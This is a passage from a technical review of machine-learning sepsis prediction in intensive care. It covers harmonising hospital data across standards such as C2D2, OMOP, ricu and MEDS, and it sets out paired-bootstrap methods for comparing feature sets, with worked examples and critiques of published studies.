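The label depends on clinicians' decisions whichever features a model uses. Wong and colleagues note that their Sepsis-3 rule finds only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If a model flags a septic patient whom nobody treated, the evaluation counts a false alarm. This lowers the measured performance of physiology-only models most, because they are the most likely to raise such alerts. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, suggests repeating the analysis with a definition that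 leaves out antibiotics. For adults, a starting point could be the infection codes that Zhu and colleagues used in eICU, without the antibiotic part of their rule, though billing codes depend on the habits of the hospital's coders.

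## Mapping hospital records to shared definitions

Like billing codes, other parts of a hospital record depend on local habits. The Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases coded heart rate as 211 until it replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008, and as 220045 afterwards. An algorithm that takes in raw codes treats the two as unrelated features, so a model trained only on the earlier records cannot use the heart rates in the later ones. Two hospitals usually differ in more than codes, and may use different units, devices and sampling schedules for the same variable. Harmonisation means converting such records to the same variables, units and time steps.

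Three kinds of tool help map hospital records to shared definitions, and they are easy to confuse. A data dictionary defines what a variable means, for example that "mean arterial pressure" is the lowest cuff reading in a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. A common data model fixes how a database stores and codes the variable, for example as a row with a standard code, a number and a unit. Extraction software finds the variable in particular databases, converts the values and returns them in one form. If a team reports only that it used a common data model, readers know how it stored blood pressures but not whether the prediction model used the lowest, latest or average value.

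### A dictionary for critical care

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's Critical Care Data Dictionary (C2D2) contains 226 data elements in nine domains, the largest of which are diagnoses (61), diagnostic tests (42) and medications (38). *Development of a Core Critical Care Data Dictionary With Common Data Elements* (Murphy, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a panel of 23 clinicians and researchers created it using a modified Delphi process, in which experts propose and rate items in rounds of surveys and also meet in person. The panel had 1,833 candidate variables. It started with broad categories, cut 191 subgroups of variables to the 36 that more than 80% of members rated critically important, and then wrote exact definitions. Twenty-one of the 23 members endorsed the dictionary.

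In C2D2, an element is more specific than a variable. Mean arterial pressure is a concept, and it becomes an element when the definition adds a time window, a measuring device and a rule for implausible values. An example is the lowest mean arterial pressure in the first 24 hours of intensive care, measured by cuff. One concept can have several elements, such as the highest and the lowest oxygen saturation in the first 24 hours.

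The device matters because a cuff measures blood pressure at intervals, while an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery, measures it continuously. Even if both were perfectly accurate, the lowest of a day's 1,440 minute-by-minute readings would usually be below the lowest of 24 hourly ones. Murphy and colleagues give the mean arterial pressure example twice, once with a cuff and once with an arterial line, so anyone using the element should check the published spreadsheet.

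Of the 226 elements, 181 (80%) are used in at least one severity score, such as SOFA. The elements used to calculate SOFA are also part of a Sepsis-3 label, so a team that took its feature set from C2D2 would still need to tag them as label components.

The panel designed C2D2 to describe critically ill patients of any age for research and quality improvement, not to predict sepsis. The panel also wanted staff to be able to fill it in by hand, and 57% of members thought 10 to 30 minutes per patient was about right. That favours a few values per patient over an hourly series. If a patient's sepsis begins at hour 10, the lowest blood pressure of the first 24 hours may come from hour 15, so a model with that feature would be predicting sepsis from its consequences. C2D2 also covers only intensive care, and it has no rule for sepsis onset, no prediction horizon and no place for derived features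 such as a change over six hours.

A team could still adapt the dictionary's definitions by changing the time window, so that "lowest in the first 24 hours" becomes "lowest in the past hour". Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally validated the dictionary and plan to test it in a study at several hospitals.

### OMOP and its vocabularies

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model is an agreed set of tables and codes. The tables centre on the person, linking each person to their hospital visits and each visit to its measurements, diagnoses, drugs and procedures. OHDSI, the research network that maintains the model, includes 544 data sources in 54 countries (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*).

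Each blood test result or vital sign reading becomes one row in the measurement table. *Definitions for the Measurement logical model*, published by the health data standards organisation HL7, lists the fields. Each row must include the person, a code for the measurement and a date. It may also include a value, a unit, the normal range, and exact copies of the hospital's own code, unit and value. Other teams can use those copies to check or redo the mapping.

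The time of day is optional, and without it nobody can tell whether a value came before or after sepsis onset on the same day. A row may also have no result if staff did the test but the database did not capture the value. A team that counts rows to see how many patients have a lactate result will therefore include some tests without results.

OMOP's codes come from a shared set of vocabularies. Each meaning should have one standard code, and all other codes with that meaning map to it. American hospitals use ICD-10-CM codes for diagnoses, British data contain Read codes, and Korean data contain KCD7 codes. OMOP converts all of these to SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary. Laboratory tests usually have codes from another vocabulary, LOINC.

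Databases converted this way still differ a great deal. Ostropolets and colleagues compared 22 of them, which together contained 742,337 standard codes. Of these, 36% occurred in only one database and 95 codes occurred in all 22. Some of the variation is natural, since countries sell different drugs. But measurements lack an established coding practice, and even body temperature appeared under seven codes.

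| Name of the code | Vocabulary | Databases | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | SNOMED CT | 2 | 1,302,569,491 |
| Body temperature | LOINC | 9 | 34,433,988 |
| Oral temperature | LOINC | 3 | 13,105,216 |
| Vital signs documented and reviewed | CPT4 | 12 | 4,168,603 |
| Temperature of skin | SNOMED CT | 1 | 794,963 |
| Temperature taking | SNOMED CT | 1 | 462,982 |
| Monitoring of temperature, external approach | ICD-10-PCS | 8 | 1,343 |

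A query for the LOINC code "Body temperature" would match about 2.5% of these records, in 9 of the 22 databases. A query for all seven codes would include some that probably record that staff took a temperature but not the reading.

OMOP doesn't specify which units to use either. HL7 notes that there is "currently no recommended unit" for individual measurements. By OHDSI convention, all values under one code should have the same unit, but *Convention Adherence*, Emory University's list of its departures from the conventions, gives haemoglobin as an example of a measurement whose unit may vary from record to record. In an OHDSI forum thread, *Harmonizing measurement numeric values and units*, a contributor says the community has suggested since 2017 that all sites convert a given measurement to the same target unit when they load their data.

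Each site also does its own conversion. In *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, a 2025 study of intensive-care registries, a Dutch registry and a network of 17 registries in Africa and Asia converted their records independently. Some fields have no OMOP equivalent. *Mapping Emergency Medicine Data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* reports that of 269 fields in an American emergency-care registry, 173 matched OMOP directly, 71 needed a transformation and 25 had no equivalent. A site can approximate a concept that has no equivalent, but this can introduce errors, according to *Bridging Gaps in Standards for the Secondary Use of Health Data*, a 2026 assessment of such standards.

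A sepsis dataset from Keck Medicine, the hospital system of the University of Southern California, illustrates mapping errors. Garofalo, Zhang and colleagues selected 8,825 patients for *Repurposing Drugs in the ICU through Real-world Data Analysis using OMOP CDM*. They had to review the local codes by hand because some had no mapping and others mapped to a different vocabulary from the one the project expected. The most common drug in their results is a cold remedy, Alka-Seltzer Plus, recorded for 8,307 patients. Paracetamol, one of its ingredients, is recorded for 8,249. Both average 21 entries per patient, with maximums of 836 for the cold remedy and 835 for paracetamol. Most of the cold-remedy entries are almost certainly ordinary paracetamol under the wrong name. A model that used the cold remedy as a feature would work at Keck but fail elsewhere.

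Garofalo and colleagues also identified their patients by diagnosis code rather than by Sepsis-3. OMOP specifies where antibiotic and culture records are stored, but each team still has to choose and write its own sepsis label.

The vocabularies also change. In a 2023 survey reported by Ostropolets and colleagues, OHDSI members complained that they could download only the current version, and that revisions to SNOMED CT's hierarchy produced different sets of codes in different versions. The same query can therefore return different records a year later, so a team needs to publish the vocabulary version along with the query.

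### ricu's concept dictionary

Extraction software can move many of these decisions from the individual hospital into one shared file. *ricu* (Bennett, Plečko and colleagues, 2021) is an R package that reads MIMIC-III, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, which together hold 319,402 intensive-care admissions. Its dictionary defines more than 100 concepts, which are clinical variables, each with a unit, a range of plausible values and a rule for summarising repeated readings. For each database, a concept also has one or more items, which are instructions for finding the data.

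When a user asks for hourly values, ricu works in four steps.

1. It collects the raw data. For heart rate in MIMIC-III, it takes the rows with code 211 or 220045; in eICU, it reads a column named "heartrate".
2. It converts units where an item requires it. MIMIC-III has seven codes for temperature, three in Celsius and four that can hold Fahrenheit values.
3. It removes values outside the plausible range, which is 0 to 300 beats a minute for heart rate, and shows a message if the recorded unit is not the expected one.
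4. It groups the readings by hour and returns the median of each group.

Anyone can read the dictionary and see exactly what "heart rate" meant in a study, which neither C2D2 nor OMOP guarantees. The hourly values still aren't fully equivalent, because a typical patient has one heart-rate reading an hour in MIMIC-III, 12 in eICU, 30 in HiRID and 60 in AmsterdamUMCdb. A brief spike has little or no effect on the median of 60 readings, but if it coincides with the single reading in MIMIC-III, it becomes the value for the whole hour.

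Bennett and colleagues found good agreement between databases for physiological variables, even across continents. Treatments are harder to map, and a Sepsis-3 label depends on them. The antibiotic concept records only that a patient received an antibiotic by any route, including on the skin, and omits the drug and dose. In Amsterdam, Williams and colleagues ignored precautionary cefotaxime, but a team can't apply that rule to this concept without the drug's name. In MIMIC-III, the prescriptions table gives dates without times. ricu sets each prescription to midday, so a start time can be wrong by up to 12 hours, twice the length of a six-hour prediction horizon. HiRID omits data on body-fluid samples, which makes the usual rule for suspected infection difficult to apply.

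With a shared dictionary, researchers can at least compute the same SOFA score from the same inputs. Bennett and colleagues point out that the share of patients with Sepsis-3 ranges from 11.3% to 49.1% across published MIMIC-III studies. They attribute part of that range to different patient selection and the rest to different code for assigning the label.

### Event streams

OMOP and ricu both require someone to decide early which records mean the same thing. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) lets teams postpone that decision. A MEDS dataset is a long list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and, if there is one, a value. It can keep every recorded event under the hospital's own code, and a team doesn't need a fixed feature list before converting the data. The team can feed the sequence directly to a neural network or calculate hourly features from it later. A converter from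 OMOP to MEDS also exists.

A team using such data must still choose its patients and define the outcome. Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, argue that this step is a major obstacle to reproducing results. They cite an attempt by Johnson and colleagues to rebuild the patient groups of published MIMIC-III studies. More than half the studies weren't described well enough to do this reliably, and the numbers of patients often differed, by up to 25%, even though everyone had the same database.

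ACES is software that extracts patients from an event stream according to a short configuration file. The file has two parts. The predicates specify which local codes count as, say, an admission, a discharge or a death. The criteria describe the task in terms of those predicates. In one example, Xu and colleagues predict death in hospital:

- The trigger is an admission.
- The input is everything up to 24 hours after admission, and must include at least five events.
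- The stay must last at least 48 hours.
- The label is whichever comes next, discharge or death.

To run the same task at another hospital, a team replaces the predicates and keeps the criteria. The two hospitals can then compare results without exchanging patient data.

MEDS standardises the format of records but not the meaning of their codes, so a Boston stream can still contain both 211 and 220045. Without mapping, the algorithm has to learn that the two codes mean the same thing, which it can do only if its training data include enough of both. ACES harmonises only the codes that define the task and leaves the features unchanged. Xu and colleagues don't include sepsis among their nine published example tasks, and they list more complex predicates and summaries as future work. A team would therefore probably have to calculate the two-point rise in SOFA first and add it to the stream as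 an event.

### Lactate from two hospitals

An invented example shows what mapping does to recorded values, whichever tool a team uses. Hospital A's main laboratory measures lactate in venous blood and reports it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Hospital B measures lactate in arterial blood with a bedside analyser, which reports it in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Each hospital has a patient under investigation between two and three o'clock, and the team wants one lactate value per patient for that hour.

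| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Code LACT-P: 27 mg/dL, drawn 14:10, result stored 15:05 | Code BG17: 2.2 mmol/L at 14:05, 3.0 at 14:30, 4.1 at 14:50 | None yet |
| Map to "lactate in blood" | 27 mg/dL | 2.2, 3.0, 4.1 mmol/L | Vein or artery; laboratory or bedside analyser |
| Convert to mmol/L | 27 × 0.111 = 3.0 | 2.2, 3.0, 4.1 | The original unit |
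| Keep values from 0.1 to 20 | 3.0 | 2.2, 3.0, 4.1 | Any extreme but real value |
| Assign to an hour by time of sampling | 14:00–15:00 | 14:00–15:00 | The wait for the result at hospital A |
| Take the median | 3.0 mmol/L | 3.0 mmol/L | The rise at hospital B, and the number of tests |

Lactate almost doubled within 45 minutes in hospital B's patient, while hospital A's patient has only one reading, so we can't tell whether lactate was rising, falling or steady. After the mapping, the two patients have identical lactate values. If the team had used the maximum or latest value instead of the median, hospital B's patient would have a lactate of 4.1.

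The first step, finding the codes, is harder than it looks in the table. A text search for "lactate" in a hospital's list of codes also finds lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme), lactate in spinal fluid, and Ringer's lactate (an intravenous fluid). A standard vocabulary doesn't remove the problem. LOINC has separate codes for lactate by mass and by amount of substance, and for different kinds of sample, so both hospitals can code their tests correctly and still end up with different standard codes.

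One millimole of lactic acid weighs about 90 mg, so 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL, and 1 mg/dL is about 0.111 mmol/L. If the unit is missing and the software reads hospital A's 27 mg/dL as 27 mmol/L, the plausibility check removes the value as out of range. But a normal result of 12 mg/dL (1.3 mmol/L) passes the check as 12 mmol/L, which would indicate a very sick patient. Hospital A's data would then show alarming lactate in healthy patients and have missing values for sick ones. Because the plausibility check can't catch this error, it's worth plotting each hospital's values side by side before training a model.

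Mapping times can cause a subtler error. Hospital A stored its result at 15:05, so the value belongs to the next hour by storage time, which is the time that matters for prediction. OMOP's measurement table has one time field per result, so a site that puts the sampling time there loses the storage time unless it records that elsewhere.

A team can recover some of the information lost by taking the median if it adds features such as the hourly minimum, maximum and latest value. It could also add the number of tests, though that feature would need the "order" tag.

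### Does mapping improve predictions?

The clearest test comes from a study that didn't predict sepsis. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used the change of record system in Boston as a natural experiment. Dates in the public MIMIC-III data are shifted, so researchers normally can't tell which patients came first, but Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years for 21,877 intensive-care stays. They used each patient's first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care and a stay of more than three days.

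One version of the data had 181 raw laboratory and vital-sign codes. For a second version, the team used expert knowledge to group these codes by hand into 68 clinical variables with common units. They merged the two heart-rate codes into one feature and the finger-prick, serum and whole-blood glucose codes into another. For each year from 2003, they trained models to predict death using data from all earlier years and tested them on that year's data.

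| Algorithm | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall in AUROC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

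The falls are measured from the first test year to the worst later year. Models using raw codes got worse quickly after the 2008 change. For length of stay, grouping cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Grouping also changed how the algorithms ranked. Logistic regression was the worst of the four at predicting death from raw codes but the second best from grouped variables, so comparing the algorithms only on raw codes would have underrated it.

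With the usual random split of the data, most of the benefit of mapping doesn't show up. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years at random, so that the training data included both record systems, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on raw codes and 0.86 on grouped variables. This gain of 0.04 compares with 0.09 when the models had to predict future years. The benefit probably depends on how much the codes change between the training and test data, and replacing the whole record system is close to the extreme case. Moving a model to a new hospital changes the codes in a similar way, but it also changes the patients and the medical practice, which grouping codes doesn't address.

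Automatic mapping did not work as well as manual mapping. Compressing the raw codes into 68 statistical components gave worse results than using them unchanged. Grouping codes by matching their descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM. The manual groups apply only to MIMIC, and Nestor and colleagues note that other record systems would need new ones.

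The 2026 preprint *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for Machine Learning-Based Sepsis Prediction in ICUs* compares 108 models trained on "matched" and "aligned" data from HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Both terms describe how patients were selected. The aligned training sets used onset matching alone, while the matched sets also required patients to have similar demographic details. The researchers had already harmonised the features of all three databases, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of harmonisation. The 108 models come from three databases, four algorithms, three combinations of input window and prediction horizon, and three ratios of patients without sepsis to patients with it.

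Adding demographic matching to alignment made little difference to the AUROC, which was the same or higher in 58 cases, by 0.019 on average, and lower in 50, by 0.017 on average. With either kind of selection, the models' AUROC often fell to around 0.50, no better than chance, on the original, unselected patients. The researchers suggest that matching removes differences between patients that a model needs. The number of features that differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis fell from 35–43 in the original data to 24–29 under the strictest matching.

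The preprint's other results need more caution. In an earlier version, *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for AI-driven Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*, models trained on all the data reached an AUROC of up to 0.82 and an AUPRC up to 4.2 times that of a random ranking. When the researchers removed some of the patients without sepsis from the training data, the AUROC exceeded 0.90 and the AUPRC was more than 41 times that of a random ranking. Removing training patients adds no information, so a tenfold gain in AUPRC on the same test patients suggests an error, perhaps that some test patients were also in the smaller training sets.

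Even without that result, the AUROC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.82, although the researchers had harmonised the features in the same way throughout. Two teams could use the same dictionary, units and hourly medians and still publish results that aren't comparable, because they chose their training patients differently.

Neither study measures how much mapping improves sepsis prediction. That would require training the same sepsis model on raw and on mapped features, then testing both versions at several hospitals. Multi-database sepsis models and the YAIB benchmark start from already mapped data, so they don't provide this comparison.

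## Measuring how much the feature set changes performance

To measure what one feature set adds to another, a team can draw both from the same mapped records and train a model on each, using the same patients, label, onset rule, prediction horizon and algorithm. It then tests both models on the same held-out patients. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, a 2026 paper, uses this method to measure how much severity scores contribute. The researchers kept the model families and the split between training and test patients, and removed SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS from the inputs. The AUROC for sepsis fell from 0.984 to 0.963. Because nothing else changed, the drop of 0.021 is due to removing the scores, apart from chance variation. Kamran's restricted comparison model differed from Epic's in more than its features, so the performance gap between those two models can't be attributed to features alone.

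A team comparing feature sets should keep everything else the same except the algorithm's settings, which it should tune separately for each set with the same number of attempts. A regularization penalty that suits seven features may be far too weak or too strong for 40.

### The difference and its interval

An AUROC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, so the difference between two AUROCs on the same patients is one too:

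ΔAUROC = AUROC with the added features − AUROC without them

ΔAUROC = (pairs gained − pairs lost) ÷ all pairs

A pair is gained if only the model with the added features ranks it correctly, and lost if only the smaller model does. A change to or from a tie counts as half a pair.

Another sample of test patients would give a different ΔAUROC. The paired bootstrap estimates by how much:

1. Make a table with one row per test patient, holding the label and the scores from both models.
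2. Draw patients from the table at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each brings both scores along. Drawing patients with and without sepsis separately keeps the two numbers constant.
3. Calculate both AUROCs on the new table and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
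5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval for ΔAUROC.

If the models score each patient every hour, the team should resample whole patients, with all their hours. Hours from the same patient are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Keeping each patient's two scores together matters because a patient who is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A sample with many hard patients lowers both AUROCs and leaves their difference much the same. In symbols:

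variance of ΔAUROC = variance of AUROC 1 + variance of AUROC 2 − 2 × covariance

Suppose two models are tested on the same patients, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, the correlation between the AUROCs is 0.8, and the gain is 0.03. The standard error of the difference is then 0.013, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.055. If the models were tested on separate groups of patients, there would be no covariance to subtract, so the standard error would be 0.028 and the interval would run from about −0.025 to 0.085, which includes zero.

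For this reason, a reader can't judge a gain by checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap. *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis*, a 2026 study of 120 patients in Vietnam, reports an AUROC of 0.75 (0.66–0.84) for the bedside score NEWS2. Adding age, sex, arrival through the emergency department and the presence of any chronic illness raised it to 0.82 (0.74–0.90). The intervals overlap considerably, yet the p-value for the comparison is 0.025. Part of the gain may still be overfitting if the team fitted the extra weights to the same 120 patients.

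*Admission laboratory parameters for early risk stratification after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of bleeding around the brain, is a good example from outside sepsis of how to report a difference. Adding laboratory and imaging data to clinical features raised the AUROC for in-hospital death by 0.006 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.042). The estimated gain was tiny, but the study could not rule out a gain of 0.04.

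The bootstrap accounts only for variation in which patients are in the test set, because the two trained models stay fixed. Training on a different sample of patients, or starting a neural network from different random weights, would produce different models. A team can account for this variation too by repeating the training over several splits and reporting the spread of ΔAUROC.

### An example with eight patients

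In an invented example, four patients have sepsis (A to D) and four do not (E to H), which makes 16 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. One model uses only vital signs, and the other also uses lactate.

| Patient | Sepsis | Score, vital signs | Pairs won | Score, with lactate | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.80 | 4 | 0.85 | 4 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |
| C | Yes | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 | 3 |
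| D | Yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 |
| E | No | 0.55 | | 0.50 | |
| F | No | 0.35 | | 0.30 | |
| G | No | 0.25 | | 0.20 | |
| H | No | 0.10 | | 0.10 | |

The model using only vital signs ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Adding lactate corrects the ranking of two pairs without misranking any others, so the AUROC rises to 14/16, or 0.875, and ΔAUROC is 0.125.

Suppose another team's exclusion rule removes patient D, perhaps because D's sepsis began soon after admission. Its vital-signs model ranks 11 of the remaining 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.917. Excluding one hard patient raised the AUROC by 0.167, more than adding lactate did. If the first team publishes 0.875 with lactate and the second publishes 0.917 without it, a reader will conclude that lactate is useless or even harmful.

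On the second team's patients, lactate doesn't improve performance. The model gets 11 of the 12 pairs right with or without it, because D was the only patient lactate helped. The gain from a feature set therefore depends on the patients, so a paper that reports a gain has to describe them.

The bootstrap shows how much the gain depends on D. With four patients drawn from each group, about 36% of the samples are missing either D or both of the patients D overtakes, F and G, so their gain is exactly zero. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.50, so eight patients are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

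### From one comparison to a grid

The difference in AUROC between two feature sets (ΔAUROC), measured with one label and one algorithm, may not hold for others. To check, a team can train every feature set with every algorithm under every label. With two feature sets, three labels and three algorithms, this takes 18 training runs and gives nine values of ΔAUROC, one for each combination of label and algorithm. The team can also use these 18 models to measure how much AUROC changes when only the algorithm or only the label changes, and compare those changes with the effect of the features.

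Drysch, Reinkemeier and colleagues (2025) published two sides of such a grid in *Streamlined machine learning model for early sepsis risk prediction in burn patients*. They used data on 6,629 patients from the German Burn Registry, 521 of whom developed sepsis during their stay. The features describe the patient at admission. The smallest set has only age, the percentage of body surface burned and two measures of burn depth. The larger sets add features such as inhalation injury, hypertension, body mass index and ear temperature.

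| AUROC | 4 features | 6 features | 8 features | 12 features | Range across feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.015 |
| Random forest | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.010 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.880 | 0.898 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.018 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.022 |
| Range across algorithms | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.013 | |

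Changing the algorithm moved the AUROC by 0.023 on average, and changing the feature set moved it by 0.016. The effect of the feature set also depended on the algorithm. Going from six features to 12 added nothing with the random forest but raised the AUROC by 0.019 with XGBoost, so studies that test only one algorithm can reach different conclusions about the same features. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and checking that would require a confidence interval for each one.

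Results in the grid are harder to compare across labels, because a new label changes which patients count as septic and therefore which pairs enter the AUROC. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, a 2025 study, trained the same kind of network on laboratory values and vital signs under two labels and got an AUROC of 0.881 with Sepsis-3 and 0.883 with the Adult Sepsis Event. Dutta and colleagues scored one trained model under both labels and found a gap of 0.04, and Cohen's team found gaps of up to 0.06 between onset rules. The 2025 study also combined its two models and reported a significant improvement, to 0.90, but it scored the combined model against a combined label, so the improvement may come from the label instead of the models.

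The safer course, as with onset rules, is to compare the gain from the added features under each label, not the AUROCs themselves.

### Comparisons across studies

Before such grids were common, the main evidence on features came from meta-analyses that compared models from different papers. In the best known, Fleuren and colleagues (2020) extracted 130 models from 28 papers published up to September 2019 and kept 111 for a regression. They regressed each model's AUROC, on a transformed scale, on 39 properties of the models and studies, such as whether the model used heart rate, how the study defined sepsis and which algorithm it used. When tested one at a time, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, laboratory values, arterial blood gases and neural networks were each associated with higher AUROCs. When the team put the significant properties into one regression and removed those that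 added little, temperature, laboratory values and the type of model remained.

That regression included a separate baseline for each paper because models from the same paper resemble one another. But if every model in a paper uses temperature, that paper can't be used to estimate performance without it. The evidence for temperature then has to come from comparisons with other papers, which had different patients and labels. Temperature is also one of the SIRS signs, so it predicts sepsis partly by definition when a study uses an older, SIRS-based label. The reviewers expected this for the variables in SIRS and SOFA. The variables' history is still useful for choosing which ones to ablate.

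A second meta-analysis gives a different list, as expected if the associations depend on which studies are pooled. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) pooled 98 models from 36 studies, including some models that predicted death or septic shock. Neither laboratory features (p = 0.77) nor temperature (p = 0.84) had a clear association with AUROC when tested alone. Models with fewer than 20 features had a pooled AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for all models.

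The clearest reason for caution about Zhang's results is the coefficient for demographic features, such as age and sex, which is −0.995 on the logit scale in the final regression. Taken literally, it means that adding a patient's age to a model would lower its AUROC from 0.87 to about 0.71. No reasonable algorithm would do so much worse with one more column, which it can ignore. In the Vietnamese study, adding age, sex and two other features for the same patients raised the AUROC. Studies that use demographic features probably differ from the rest in some other way, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their comparisons reflect combinations of methods, not isolated effects.

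Ranges compiled from separate studies have the same problem. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* puts emergency department models that use only triage vital signs and demographic details in the high 0.70s to low 0.80s, and models with more data often above 0.85 to 0.90. The difference of nearly 0.1 can't simply be attributed to the extra data, because the same review includes a triage model that reached 0.94 using vital signs and free text, without laboratory values.

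Patient selection can produce a high AUROC with almost any feature set. *Development of a machine learning–based sepsis prediction model for real-world clinical settings* (Hwang, You and colleagues, 2026) left out vital signs because the hospital's records of them were patchy, and still reached 0.95 with laboratory values, age and other illnesses. But its 22,400 patients were selected by two routes. Those with sepsis could come from any department of a Seoul hospital, while those without it had all come to the emergency department with fever or a low temperature. A model can score well on such data by recognising the tests and illnesses typical of each route, so the 0.95 doesn't show that vital signs are unnecessary.

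*Online Sepsis Prediction Using Vital Signs and Multiscale Temporal-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2026) compares its six-vital-sign model, with an AUROC of 0.883, with published models on the same competition data, including one with 40 inputs and an AUROC of 0.964. The six-feature model used only 3,766 records, chosen because at least half of their vital signs were present around the key hours, while the 40-input model used all 40,336. The gap of 0.08 could therefore come from the 34 missing inputs, how hard the selected records were to predict, or the algorithm. Running six-feature and 40-feature versions of one model on the same 3,766 records would have shown how much the feature set mattered.

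### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies have used the ideal design to answer the most obvious question, which is how much laboratory values add to vital signs in one group of patients. The four comparisons below come closest, but each departs from that design.

| Study | Patients | When the model predicts | AUROC without laboratory values | AUROC with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
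| Bunch and colleagues | 100 children, intensive care, Dhaka | Diagnosis over the same 24 hours, no horizon | 0.945 (0.890–0.983) | 0.945 (0.881–0.986) | 0.000 |
| *Early Sepsis Prediction Using Publicly Available Data* | 11,312 adults, 15 American sites | After the first hour, for any sepsis diagnosis | 0.871 | 0.922 | +0.051 |
| *AI-powered skin spectral imaging* | Intensive-care patients | Diagnosis with data from the first hour, or the first ten hours | 0.90 (0.87–0.92) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | +0.04 |
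| *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk* | MIMIC-IV | Real-time prediction | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) | 0.76 (0.74–0.77) | +0.01 |

*Utilizing Machine Learning for Diagnostic Assistance of Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Bunch, Shaima and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from including laboratory values. The aim was a model for hospitals without a reliable laboratory. The study compared a logistic regression on ten features with one that left out the three laboratory values (platelets, white cells and haemoglobin). For septic shock, the AUROC was 0.870 with laboratory values and 0.878 without them.

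The equal performance is weak evidence that laboratory values don't matter. With 40 septic children and 60 others there are 2,400 pairs, so moving one septic child from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.025. The paper gives an interval for each model but not for the difference between them. Laboratory values also have little to add because the smaller feature set already covers much of what the label rates. The label is the Phoenix score, a paediatric counterpart of SOFA that rates breathing, circulation, clotting and consciousness. The smaller set includes blood pressure, the Glasgow Coma Scale and oxygen saturation relative to the oxygen the child receives, all from the same 24 hours as the label.

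The two models also differ in how well their predicted probabilities match outcomes, which the AUROC doesn't measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), so lower is better. It was 0.086 with laboratory values and 0.163 without. At an alert threshold of 0.30, the model with laboratory values had a specificity of 85%, and the one without had 8%, which means that it flagged nearly every child. The likely cause is the tuning, not the missing blood tests. The coefficient for the oxygen ratio was −2.78 in the larger model and −0.33 in the smaller one, which suggests that the smaller model had a much heavier penalty that pulled all its probabilities towards the middle. This preserved the ranking of patients, but the 0.30 threshold no longer meant the same thing. Recalibrating the smaller model, by rescaling its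 probabilities to match the observed rates, would allow a fairer test of whether leaving out laboratory values makes predictions worse.

The largest of the four studies, *Early Sepsis Prediction Using Publicly Available Data* (2025), used a hospital dataset called CHoRUS. One feature set summarised the first hour of continuous monitoring as the mean, minimum and maximum of heart rate, breathing rate, systolic pressure and temperature. Another contained data from the patient record, including lactate, platelets, creatinine and bilirubin if the results came back within that hour. The researchers tested each set and their combination with three algorithms.

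| Test AUROC | Monitored vital signs | Patient record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.922 |
| LightGBM | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.895 |
| HistGB (boosted trees) | 0.875 | 0.914 | 0.920 |

Adding the record to the vital signs gained 0.051, 0.044 and 0.045, which is reassuringly steady across algorithms. The paper gives no intervals. It does give enough to check whether the three columns describe the same test cases. If p is the share of cases with sepsis, then

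1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

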